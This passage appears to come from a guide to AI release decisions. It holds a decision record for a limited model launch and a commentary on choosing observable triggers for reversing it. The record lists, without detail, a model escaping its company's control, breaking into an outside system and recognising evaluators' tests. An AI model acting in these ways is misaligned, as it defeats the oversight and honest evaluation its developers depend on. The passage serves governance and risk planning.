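|---|---|
| Decision | Offer the model to selected users and keep the weights private |
| Options rejected | Release to everyone; wait six months; never release |
| Main assumptions | Full release has an avertable risk of 1.5%; limited release has a tenth of that and 30% of the benefit |
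| Worst cases considered | Help with a weapon; escape from the company's control; a careless rival |
| Reasons to withdraw the model | A user obtains working help with a weapon; the model breaks into an outside system |
| Reasons to reconsider | A rival releases an equivalent model; outside testers find that the model recognises their tests |
| Who can reverse the decision | The chief executive or the board's safety committee, each acting alone |
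| Review date | 1 March 2027, or within 48 hours of any event listed above |

The reasons for reversing the decision must be observable events. "The avertable risk rises above 3%" would be useless, because nobody can measure that risk and the people who made the decision would also make the new estimate. The list of worst cases lets a critic point out a missing one, and adding it could change the answer under either cautious rule. The company should also name any directors who disagreed and record what they expected to happen, so that on 1 March it can compare their predictions with its own.
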